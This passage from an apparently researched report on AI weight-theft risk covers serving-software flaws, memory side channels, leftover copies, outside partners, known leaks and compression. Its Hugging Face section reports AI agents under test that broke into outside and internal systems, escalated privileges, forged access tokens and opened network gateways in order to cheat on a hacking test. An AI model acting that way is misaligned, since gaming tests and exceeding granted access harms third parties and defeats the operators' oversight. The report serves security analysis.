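Faster starts do not always require more copies of the weights. Kim and colleagues found that loading the weights took only 5 to 11% of a cold start. For one model with seven billion weights, it took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds. Most of the rest was spent preparing the software, work that each server repeated with the same result. The compiled code that saved the most time when reused was 34 megabytes and contained no weights. Their system, CAIRN, shares this material and puts a single copy of the weights in a memory pool that every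 server in the cluster reads directly. It made cold starts four to five times faster on two real servers with an emulated pool. Kim and colleagues tested a cluster of 16 servers only in simulation.

A shared pool reduces the number of copies but not the number of machines that can read one. In the layered formula, it moves risk from the individual nodes to the shared systems, which helps only if the operator guards the pool better than it could have guarded the separate copies. Very large models also take longer to load than the small ones in these tests. With standard software, just loading the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took between 45 and 117 seconds, so operators have the most reason to keep extra copies of the models that are most worth stealing.

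### Flaws in serving software and stores

A serving program has to read the weights, so an attacker who can run code inside it can usually read them too. The best documented flaw of this kind affected several products. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces it to how serving programs on different machines exchange messages. The receiving program rebuilt Python objects from incoming data without checking that it was safe, so a malicious message could make the program run an attacker's code.

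Oligo, a security firm, first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack. It then found the same pattern in other projects. Programmers had copied files between them, sometimes line for line. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* lists Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular Max, and the popular open-source programs vLLM and SGLang among the affected products. According to Cyber Security News, a successful attacker could run code, gain higher privileges and copy model data. It also reports that Oligo found thousands of exposed connection points that used the same messaging library. An operator that ran both vLLM and SGLang to avoid depending on one program would have had the same weakness in both.

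Most of the known flaws are of familiar types. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, a 2026 study, examined 295 security advisories for software packages related to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. All three can let an outsider run code. The study found no new kind of programming error specific to language models, which suggests that established methods of finding and preventing such errors should work here too.

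Other flaws are a greater threat to customers than to weights. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a tool that sends a server many valid but unusual combinations of simultaneous requests. In eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, it found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten. In the most serious group, the server failed to keep the working data of different requests separate. Others slowed or crashed the service. None of these types would by itself let an attacker take the model, so counting all the vulnerabilities in serving software overstates the danger to weights.

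The stores from which servers fetch their files have also had serious flaws. The release notes for Artifactory, one such store, list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, as Willison (2026) noted after the July intrusion. By OpenAI's account, one flaw gave ordinary users administrator rights, another let an attacker run code on the store, and a third let an attacker replace a trusted software image. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its machines ran the substituted image. If a serving node had run it, the attacker would have gained the node's permission to read weights without having to break into the weight store.

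### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public store of AI models and datasets and also keeps private files for its customers. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill with some safeguards switched off, and they went looking for the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concludes that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

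The agents got in through the servers that process uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the entry to two weaknesses that allowed a malicious dataset to run code. According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of these production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and, in under 13 hours, went from a single process on one server to administrator-level access in several clusters. One stolen credential gave them a list of about 54 clusters, though OpenAI describes entry to only a few.

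Neither company has reported that the agents took any private model weights. OpenAI lists production credentials, four private code repositories, rows from private datasets and private files belonging to a hacking benchmark, the largest of which was 731 megabytes. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test, and that no other customer-facing models were affected. It also found no sign of tampering with public models.

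The agents may not have wanted any weights. They downloaded the 731-megabyte file from a user's account with an access token they had forged using Hugging Face's own signing material, and a private model in the same account might well have been as easy to take. Hugging Face's conclusions also depend on the records it could recover, which cover about 17,600 actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and points out that the intrusion reached farther than the five datasets. It certainly reached the code and credentials.

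On June 27, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to the same hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The earlier example with alarms assumed that the operator would act as soon as one sounded, so the benefit it described is lost when people judge an alarm harmless.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained login tokens for the service that stores the company's keys, passwords and other secrets. They used this access to open network gateways that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. An intruder with enough rights in a secrets service can decrypt whatever its keys protect, however strong the encryption. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked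 real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A model under test may already be running on the same internal network as the weights, which an outside attacker would first have to break into.

### Reading weights from the accelerator

An attacker may also try to read the unencrypted weights in accelerator memory from outside the serving software. The weights are usually also unencrypted on the link between a server's main processor and its accelerators, unless the operator uses confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while it is being processed.

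*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three positions from which an outsider could take weights on their way to the chip: another machine in the same data center, such as one belonging to a different customer; an accelerator outside the deployment but on the same high-speed network; and a device that someone with physical access attaches to the hardware. Earlier research had produced working attacks. Hermes rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded traffic on the link to the accelerator, and TunnelS read accelerator memory through the link's idle capacity without interrupting the model.

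Raw memory doesn't label which numbers belong to which layer, but a thief can work this out fairly easily because ordinary serving software places weights in long unbroken stretches and loads the layers in order. CloakLM removes that regularity by loading the layers in random order and scattering each one across two-megabyte pages of memory, which it can reshuffle later. It also fills the link's idle capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone reading through it. The model runs as before because the serving software tracks where everything is.

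Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. They reported the share of memory laid out in unbroken order for two of the models, and in both it fell from over 90% to below 3%. Their version of the TunnelS attack reassembled as much as 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours when the software was unprotected, but could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time with CloakLM. Because of the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, but the models answered as quickly as before.

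These results are encouraging, but the main test used a simple attack. The attacker tried different orders of the memory fragments, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10^35 orders, far too many to try them all. A better attack might use patterns in the numbers to find each page's neighbors one at a time, but the tests did not include one. The Hermes test was weaker still, because Jain and colleagues lacked the special hardware and had to emulate the recording. Their target was a small classifier, and the accuracy of the rebuilt version fell from about 90% to 50%, the same as random guessing. They aim only to make theft harder, and accept that determined attackers may find a way around the defense.

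CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system, drivers and serving software are trustworthy. An attacker who gets in through a flaw like the one Oligo found is already inside the trusted software and can use it to find each page. The extra traffic also slows loading, by 9 seconds for the smallest model and 35 for the largest. At the same rate, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 15 minutes longer to start, unless the operator could spread the delay over several chips. Few operators that have paid for sub-second loading would accept that delay, though they could leave out the extra traffic and keep the shuffling.

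### Copies that nobody deleted

When a developer replaces a model, complete copies of the old weights may remain in node caches, backups, converted formats and researchers' own directories. Destroying the encryption key makes all the copies that depend on it unreadable at once, but it doesn't affect copies encrypted under a different key or saved unencrypted.

OpenAI had to track down such copies after the July intrusion. By July 23 it had reported that all workloads of the model family involved were shut down and the weights were locked. Six days later it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still getting a little traffic. It then moved the family to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began encrypting the weights under new keys. Only a few staff had used the main model, and the whole company was working on the response.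 A routine clean-up of an old commercial model would involve searching far more places with much less urgency.

Leftover keys cause the same trouble. In a separate test run on July 19, agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package store's cache that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

This is why RAND treats less secure extra copies as a separate attack route. Suppose the main store has a 0.1% chance of theft a year and a forgotten test copy has a 5% chance. The total risk is then about 5.1% a year. Spending heavily to halve the risk to the main store would still leave the total just over 5%, while deleting the test copy would reduce it to 0.1%.

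An inventory of copies is therefore more valuable than its modest cost suggests, but it lists only the copies that someone recorded. RAND also observes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible access to the whole file. If researchers can run experiments through an interface that never releases the weights, they have much less reason to make private copies.

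## What do more regions and outside partners add?

Keeping an inventory of copies gets harder once some are in other companies' buildings. A developer can spread its copies to new locations in three ways. It can open another site and run it just like the others, rent machines from a company with its own staff and software, or give a copy to a customer to run on the customer's own premises.

### Three kinds of growth

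A new site run the same way as the existing ones mostly adds physical risk, because more guards, technicians and delivery drivers can get close to the machines, and many of them work for contractors. The site uses the developer's existing software and administrators, and the existing security team monitors its alarms, so a break-in over the network becomes only slightly more likely.

A site abroad is also under another government, which may be able to order local staff to open the building, hand over a disk or keep quiet about a search. This risk grows more with the number of countries than with the number of buildings, because five sites in one country are all subject to the same courts and intelligence services. Export controls may limit which countries a developer can choose.

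An outside partner brings the same physical and legal risks, along with its own administrator accounts, update software, suppliers and security team. That team decides what counts as an alarm and when to tell the developer. One stolen administrator account at the partner could give a thief access to every site it runs, so each partner adds a new cause of theft shared by all its sites.

When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer gives up most of its control. The customer's administrators usually have the complete file, and the developer may never see the logs that would show someone copying it. In 2024 a customer's employee leaked Miqu, a model from the French developer Mistral. Customers also differ widely in how well they guard their systems, and a thief can target the least secure.

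The invented fleet in the layered example had a 5.0% chance of theft a year. The table shows the chance after adding ten places of each kind, assuming that the partner is exactly as careful as the developer and that each customer's copy has a 1% chance of theft a year.

| Ten new places | What they add to the formula | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own sites | Ten sites at 0.1% each | 5.9% |
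| One partner's sites | Ten sites at 0.1% each, the partner's shared systems at 2%, and 100 people at 0.002% each | 8.0% |
| Ten customers' premises | Ten copies at 1% each | 14% |

The partner's shared systems account for most of the gap between the first two rows, adding about two percentage points whether the partner has one site or fifty. The customer figure is the least certain, since the risk might be far below 1% at a bank with a strong security team and far above it at a small firm.

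### From one named partner to several

In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. Other outside parties used its most capable models through an API. OpenAI did not say how many people at Microsoft could read the weights.

By late 2026, Anthropic's current and planned hosts included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Fluidstack. The comparison with OpenAI's promise is inexact, because OpenAI is a different developer and its promise covered only unreleased models. Some of these hosts may hold no weights, or only those of smaller models. Still, serving one family of models can now involve half a dozen outside companies, and Anthropic's announcements do not give the number of people with access at each.

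Who can read the weights depends more on who runs the software beneath the model than on who owns the building. A landlord who supplies only space and power has staff near the machines, but if the disks are encrypted and the developer holds the keys, those staff would have to attack the running hardware. If a cloud company also manages the operating system or the layer below it, its administrators could read the memory of a running server on ordinary hardware. If a partner runs the serving software itself and sells access under its own name, its engineers may need permission to load the weight files. A developer could have all three arrangements at once for the same model, and a list of partners does not show which arrangement each one has.

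### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a company that runs models for other businesses. It mostly serves open models, whose weights anyone can download. It was breached twice in October 2026, first through its own credentials and then through another company's cloud.

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The attacker reached keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9 it corrected this, saying the attacker had also reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts.

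So the first breach involved weights, though Fireworks has not explained what "incomplete" means. The files could be models still in training or parts of finished ones. They were probably customers' modified versions of open models, since the originals are free to download. There is no sign in the published accounts that a leading closed model was among them.

The second breach began on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the attacker used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorized job, according to a Fireworks notice quoted in Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands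 of files, some with customer data. That report ties the incomplete models to the first breach. Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data" for the second, so it is unclear whether that breach exposed any weights.

A Fireworks customer who had checked the company's security thoroughly could still have missed the second route, because it went through a cloud provider that supplied Fireworks. In the layered formula, that provider is one more shared system, and the customer may not know it exists.

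The breaches also show how long a partner can delay the data owner's response. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to analyze customers' chats with its AI. It first heard on November 2, nine days after the second breach and nearly four weeks after Fireworks had discovered the first. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the rest of the sequence. The first warning appeared to concern only synthetic test data, but Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning anyway. It learned on November 6 that customer data might be involved and received the final list of affected data on November 8.

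Notion lost chat transcripts, but the same delay would be far too long for weights. At one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data center, an attacker could copy out the 805 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in under two hours. A developer that hears about the breach nine days later can still investigate, but it is too late to stop the transfer.

Uber was told sooner but still lost data. On October 7, a day after Fireworks had begun to contain the first breach, someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. According to David, Uber's alerts never fired. Uber cut the connection when Fireworks notified it on October 9. A partner can therefore detect an intrusion promptly while its credentials for other companies' systems still work.

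The attackers do not seem to have been after weights. Fireworks links the intrusions to a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, a trade known as LLMjacking. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day at some victims. Such criminals can easily sell stolen access but would struggle to sell a huge file of weights, so they may leave the file alone even when they can reach it, though a spy agency with the same access would have different priorities.

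### Stolen prompts and stolen hardware

Intruders stole customers' prompts from three other inference providers during 2026, and the providers learned of it only when outsiders told them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos found the breaches. They put unique false credentials into about two million prompts and waited for someone to use them. Each credential went to only one provider, so its use identified the source of the leak.

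The earliest breach began in mid-July, and the researchers were still sending bait in November, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Secrets from two of the providers were found in use on a single rented server, so one attacker appears to have been inside both at once. Using two hosts therefore doesn't guarantee that their risks are independent. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, removed three of them but had not named them by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A developer choosing a host from the same market could not have learned from public information which ones had been breached.

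No published account reports that the intruders took weights. In the largest breach, they copied even requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so they were probably collecting traffic where it entered the network, some distance from the servers that hold the model. The bait could not have revealed a theft of weights, because it exposes a thief only when they try a false password, and someone can run a stolen model on a private machine without contacting anyone. Three providers that missed months of prompt theft might also have missed a single large download.

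Dragos also found that some companies handled data in ways their customers had not agreed to. One routing service quietly sent part of its traffic on to a marketplace of other sellers. An unnamed Chinese laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the bait prompts that Dragos sent to the laboratory's models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be kept or collected. These cases again concern prompts, but a contract that restricts who may copy weights would have the same weakness if the developer could not check compliance.

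Thieves have also stolen data center equipment, though apparently no weights with it. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports more than $100 million in losses in transit since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a site in Georgia, and $13 million of equipment disappeared. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas also vanished after someone interfered with its GPS tracker. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a total of $150 million in hardware thefts across the industry.

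The stolen shipments were new machines on their way to construction sites. They had no model on them, so these losses don't count as weight thefts. They still matter because every new site needs hundreds of deliveries, and later ongoing repairs and disposals. A gang that can steal a truck under police escort might also steal one carrying used drives, though encryption would protect those drives if the keys were stored elsewhere. A more patient attacker could tamper with new equipment and let it arrive, which would be worse for the developer than losing the truck.

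### When a partner is the safer choice

Despite these cases, a developer may be safer on a large cloud company's machines than on its own. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023, when VentureBeat interviewed its head of security, Jason Clinton. Clinton led a small team and spent nearly half of the working week protecting the file that held Claude's weights. New clusters and chips arrived every month, and qualified security engineers were scarce. That team would have struggled to guard a dozen buildings on several continents, something the largest cloud companies had done for years.

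Large hosts also tend to learn of attacks early, as they did with the PHP flaws. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money if its models leaked. But Google develops competing models, which gives Anthropic a reason to limit what Google's staff can read.

The Fireworks breaches are weak evidence against this argument. Fireworks was founded in 2022, and its breaches are a poor guide to how well Amazon or Google guards a site. The Dragos study doesn't name its three providers, so outsiders can't tell whether they were large or small.

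In the invented fleet, a partner has to be about four times as safe as the developer to add no more exposure than the developer's own new sites would. Ten more of the developer's own sites brought total exposure to 5.9%. Ten sites at a partner whose sites, systems and staff were each four times as safe would bring it to 5.8%, and ten at a partner ten times as safe would bring it to 5.3%. But if the developer divided the ten sites among five partners that were each ten times as safe, each with its own shared systems and 100 people with access, the total would be 6.1%, higher than if it had built the sites itself. A good partner helps more when it replaces weak sites. Moving ten of the developer's original twenty sites to the partner that is ten times as safe would lower exposure from 5.0% to 4.3%.

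A developer that cares about theft therefore has reason to use a few hosts with strong security and run many machines at each. But chips are scarce, and a company short of capacity rents from whoever has some, so commercial pressure favors using more hosts, including less secure ones.

### Outside evaluators

Developers also give access to organizations that test models for dangerous abilities. The number of these evaluators depends on how many models a developer releases and how many groups test each one, not on the size of the fleet, because evaluators don't serve customers. The UK's AI Security Institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

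*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts this access into three levels. The paper draws on discussions with 39 experts. RUSI, a British defense institute, published it with support from Google.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Can the evaluator read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts, and basic documents | No |
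| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as the probability of each output token, and the ability to train the model further | Not the full set |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and internal documents | Yes |

Only white-box access exposes the weights to direct theft. A developer can let evaluators inspect the weights on its own machines, which adds people with access but no new site. Sending them the file is much closer to putting a copy on a customer's premises. Meta's LLaMA became public in 2023 after the company distributed it to approved researchers.

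Lower levels of access still carry risk. Hurel and colleagues point out that a thief can steal an evaluator's login and use it to gain wider permissions, and that accounts sometimes stay open after the work is done. If a test takes one month and the account stays open for another twelve, a thief has thirteen months to use it instead of one, and the chance of misuse is roughly thirteen times as high.

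We do not know how often any of this happens. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that not all of their examples come from evaluations. Their example of lingering access is a folder that a contractor left open to the public, which listed websites for use in training Anthropic's models. It contained no weights, and there was no sign of misuse.

Refusing evaluators altogether would remove a small risk of theft, but developers would then know less about what a stolen model could do. Hurel and colleagues argue that black-box tests can miss problems because evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts and cannot see why the model answers as it does. Evaluators have the strongest case for looking inside the most dangerous models, which are also the ones whose weights developers most want to protect.

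## What do the known leaks of model weights show?

The two best-known leaks of language model weights both came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. Mistral gave an early model, later known as Miqu, to a few customers, and Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers. In a third case, intruders broke into NovelAI, and its image model spread across the internet. These leaks are the closest thing to data on how often copies leak, but there are few of them and the models were unusual.

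### Miqu, January 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The same day, according to VentureBeat, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The model used the same prompt format (the layout for questions) as Mistral's models, and people guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected that Mistral itself had quietly leaked the model, since it often released models without announcing them.

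The *miqu-1-70b* upload by miqudev contained three compressed versions of the model in GGUF, a file format that lets people run models on ordinary computers. The averages in the last column are calculated using the model's total of about 69 billion weights.

| Version | Size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| q4_K_M | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| Uncompressed, for comparison (not in the upload) | 138 GB | 16 |

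Users were testing the model by the next day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most tests. It also beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, in some, and in one it beat every language model except GPT-4. The forum thread *Is the difference really significant?* gives Miqu a score of 82.91 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. VentureBeat also reported that Miqu came close to GPT-4 on that test. Scores on it typically vary by about 3% between runs, so small gaps mean little. A tester quoted by Second State put Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, which rates conversation, and at about 61% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The results suggest that Miqu was roughly as good as Mistral Medium. Far better models have since appeared, but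 GPT-4 was then the strongest in the world by most measures, and Miqu, a free file, came near it on at least one test.

A user called 152334H soon converted the largest file back to a 16-bit format. This could not restore the lost precision, but it gave people a version in a standard format to build on. Featherless AI's *miqu-1-70b-sf* lists the converted model's scores as 75.5% on MMLU, a broad exam, and 67.7% on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. In *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, the user Nexesenex compressed the model to fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

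Nexesenex also thought that the smallest leaked file had most probably been made from a 16-bit original. If the leaker made it, the customer must also have had an uncompressed copy, and the leaker chose to publish only smaller ones. Alternatively, Mistral may have compressed the files before sending them out. We would need to know who compressed them to tell whether compression made the leak easier or only made the model more convenient to share.

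Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak about three days after the upload. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had already made public, so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. The training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, in September 2023. The watermark, a hidden mark in the file, may have led Mistral to the customer, but Mensch did not explain how the company found the source.

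Mistral made no visible attempt to have the files removed. Mensch instead proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the model's page, and miqudev's page history shows that the edit was made. When one user asked for the model's removal in the discussion thread *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. The files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025. In May 2026, Featherless AI was still hosting *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0*, a model descended from the leaked weights, with a warning that commercial use could bring legal trouble.

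### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, the largest version of which had 65 billion weights. Unlike companies that offered only an API, Meta let researchers download the weights if it approved their applications, which CyberScoop reported it judged case by case. On March 3, about a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and torrents of the model soon spread widely.

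One user suggested that Meta add the torrent link to its LLaMA code page, beside the link to the application form. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the approval process. The magazine also reported that the leaker, who went by "llamanon", had forgotten to remove a unique identifier that could reveal who had received that copy. This is the only report of the identifier, and Meta took no visible action in the following days.

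LLaMA's weights may not have leaked only through the torrent. When The Verge asked the programmer shawwn about downloading LLaMA from 4chan, shawwn replied that the files had come from Facebook itself. An approval process protects the weights only if the download system refuses everyone who hasn't been approved and every approved researcher keeps the files private.

Meta told CyberScoop that it shared models with researchers so that they could help evaluate them. In a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, US senator Hawley (2023) and a Senate colleague asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They were worried about spam, fraud and malware. But the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* argued that open models had so far done much more good than harm. It also noted that, after the leak, careful researchers would follow Meta's rules while bad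 actors ignored them. A Stanford team that had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, was holding back its weights while it talked to Meta.

A few months later Meta released Llama 2 to the public, and Mistral used it to build the model that leaked as Miqu. One commenter in the Hugging Face thread argued that Llama 2 would not have existed without the first leak. The failure of its restrictions may well have influenced Meta, but a commenter's opinion is weak evidence for that.

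### NovelAI and Fireworks AI

NovelAI sells access to AI tools that write stories and draw pictures. Intruders broke into its systems on October 6, 2022. The weights of its image model leaked, though an encyclopedia entry hosted by iiab.live mentions only stolen source code. Hobbyists used the weights to build many of the anime-style image generators that followed. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

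NovelAI tried to get some of its material taken down. GitHub (2022), the code-sharing site, published a takedown notice from the company on November 30, nearly eight weeks after the breach. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted the owners of at least some of the pages so that they could make changes. Such a notice can't remove copies that people have already saved.

The thieves also got source code, so they probably entered the systems where NovelAI's engineers stored their work rather than the servers that handled customer requests. If so, the breach is an example of the risk from shared systems in the layered formula, and adding more servers would have made little difference to that risk.

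Fireworks AI's first breach of October 2026 is a later confirmed case, but a partial one, because the weights the intruder reached were incomplete. Greig reports that it affected only a limited number of the company's more than 10,000 customers. David notes that Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials. According to 杨, Fireworks found no sign that the intruder had seen customers' prompts or the models' answers, which suggests that the weights were in storage for training jobs and not on servers in use. Nobody has reported seeing the files in public.

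Fireworks did not mention weights in its first notice, so anyone who compiled a list of weight leaks in October would have left the company out. The investigation was still open in November.

### The four cases compared

| | NovelAI (2022) | LLaMA (2023) | Miqu (2024) | Fireworks AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the copy | The developer | Probably an approved researcher | A customer, through an employee | A company that runs models for others |
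| How many others held one | Unknown | Unknown number of approved researchers | "A few selected customers" | Unknown |
| How it got out | Break-in | Torrent link on 4chan | Upload to Hugging Face, link on 4chan | Stolen internal credentials |
| Compressed? | Unknown | No sign of it | Yes | Unknown |
| Source traced? | Nobody named in public | Identifier reported, nobody named by Meta | Yes, to a customer's employee | To a criminal group |

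The number of serving nodes does not seem to have mattered in any of these cases. Miqu leaked even though only a few customers had it, but the number of customers understates the exposure. One employee was enough to leak the file, and each customer could have had many employees with access to it.

Tracing the leaks did not recover the weights. Mistral knew the source of its leak within about three days, but by then people around the world had the model on their own computers. A customer who knows that a leak can be traced may guard the file more carefully, but the person who leaked Miqu either did not know about the watermark or was not deterred by it.

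Several other incidents from 2026 resemble these but did not involve stolen weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. It also published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging mistake, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). A file of weights would be harder to publish by accident because it is much bigger. Distillation may help explain why so few thefts of weights have come to light, since a company that can learn enough from a model's answers has less reason to steal the model.

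### Why the record is hard to use

Miqu and LLaMA show what can happen when a developer gives others the weights file. They provide little evidence about copies in a guarded fleet, where the developer's own staff control the machines and can watch for large transfers. The two leaks are therefore most relevant to copies on customers' premises, the riskiest kind of growth discussed in the last section.

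The developers also had less to lose than a company with a leading closed model has today. Mistral was already working on better models, and Meta had intended many people to have LLaMA. NovelAI and Mistral had both started from public models, so a thief gained only what their extra training had added. A company that expected a leak to be a disaster would presumably share its weights with fewer people and check on them more carefully, but its model would also attract more capable thieves.

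The Miqu and LLaMA leaks are public knowledge because the people who leaked the weights wanted the public to have them. A spy agency or a rival company would want to keep its theft secret. None of the four cases is a known theft from a leading developer's serving fleet, but that would not be surprising even if such thefts had happened. Suppose that one secret theft in ten eventually becomes public. The chance that none had come out would then be 73% if there had been three thefts, and 35% if there had been ten.

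It is also not known how many models developers have shared without a leak. For example, Mistral still invites people to ask for the weights of Mistral Medium 1.0, which it retired in June 2025, but does not say how many people have received them (Mistral AI, *Mistral Medium 1.0*, 2023). If Mistral had shared the Miqu model with five customers, one leak would mean a rate of 20% per customer. If developers across the industry had given out 500 such copies over the same period and only this one had leaked, the rate would be 0.2%. The earlier example assumed 1% a year for each customer's copy, and there is too little public evidence to tell whether that is too high or too low.

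LLaMA looks worse, even with generous assumptions. Suppose that 10,000 people had the weights for a week before the leak. That is about 192 person-years of access, so one leak implies a rate of about 0.5% per person per year, roughly 260 times the figure used for staff in the layered example. With 1,000 recipients, the rate would be about 5%. Part of the difference is hindsight, because LLaMA attracts attention for having leaked so fast. But part of it is probably real, because an employee who leaks weights risks a job and a lawsuit, whereas many LLaMA recipients had never worked for Meta and could reasonably have thought that the model was meant to be widely used.

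## Are compressed copies easier to steal, and how much ability do they keep?

The files that leaked as Miqu used only 3 to 6 bits per weight, yet the model performed nearly as well as Mistral's best. Many serving fleets also run compressed copies, so a thief who reaches a serving node may find one there instead of the developer's original. A compressed copy takes less time to send out of a data center and fewer machines to run. It is also less precise, and how much ability it loses depends mostly on how heavily it was compressed.

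### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short, evenly spaced list. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. Software divides the weight by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores only that number. To use the weight, the software multiplies the stored number by the step size. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7, but two bits can represent only four, such as −2 to 1. The example below uses a step of 0.06 for 4 bits and 0.25 for 2 bits.

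| Original weight | Stored in 4 bits | Restored | Stored in 2 bits | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −0.13 | −2 | −0.12 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −0.44 | −7 | −0.42 | −2 | −0.50 |

The average error is about six times as large with 2 bits as with 4. The model can tolerate small errors because each step of its arithmetic adds up thousands of products, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

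The step sizes take up space as well. In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, according to *QATFactory* (2026), so each weight takes up 4.25 bits. Developers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A "4-bit" file is therefore usually somewhat larger than a quarter of the original.

### Ability at 8, 4 and fewer bits

At 8 bits, the loss of ability is often hard to tell from ordinary variation. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, that choose an answer from a fixed list. Restarting a server with the same settings changed up to 0.9% of 2,400 answers. Compressing the models to 8 bits changed between 0.9% and 2.1% of answers, and compressing to 4 bits changed between 3.5% and 5.8%.

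Many of those changes cancelled out. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model got only six fewer right than the original, although its file had shrunk from 54 gigabytes to 16.6. Compression made 436 answers worse and about 430 better. A thief probably would not care about the 436 worse answers, though a company whose software relies on particular answers might.

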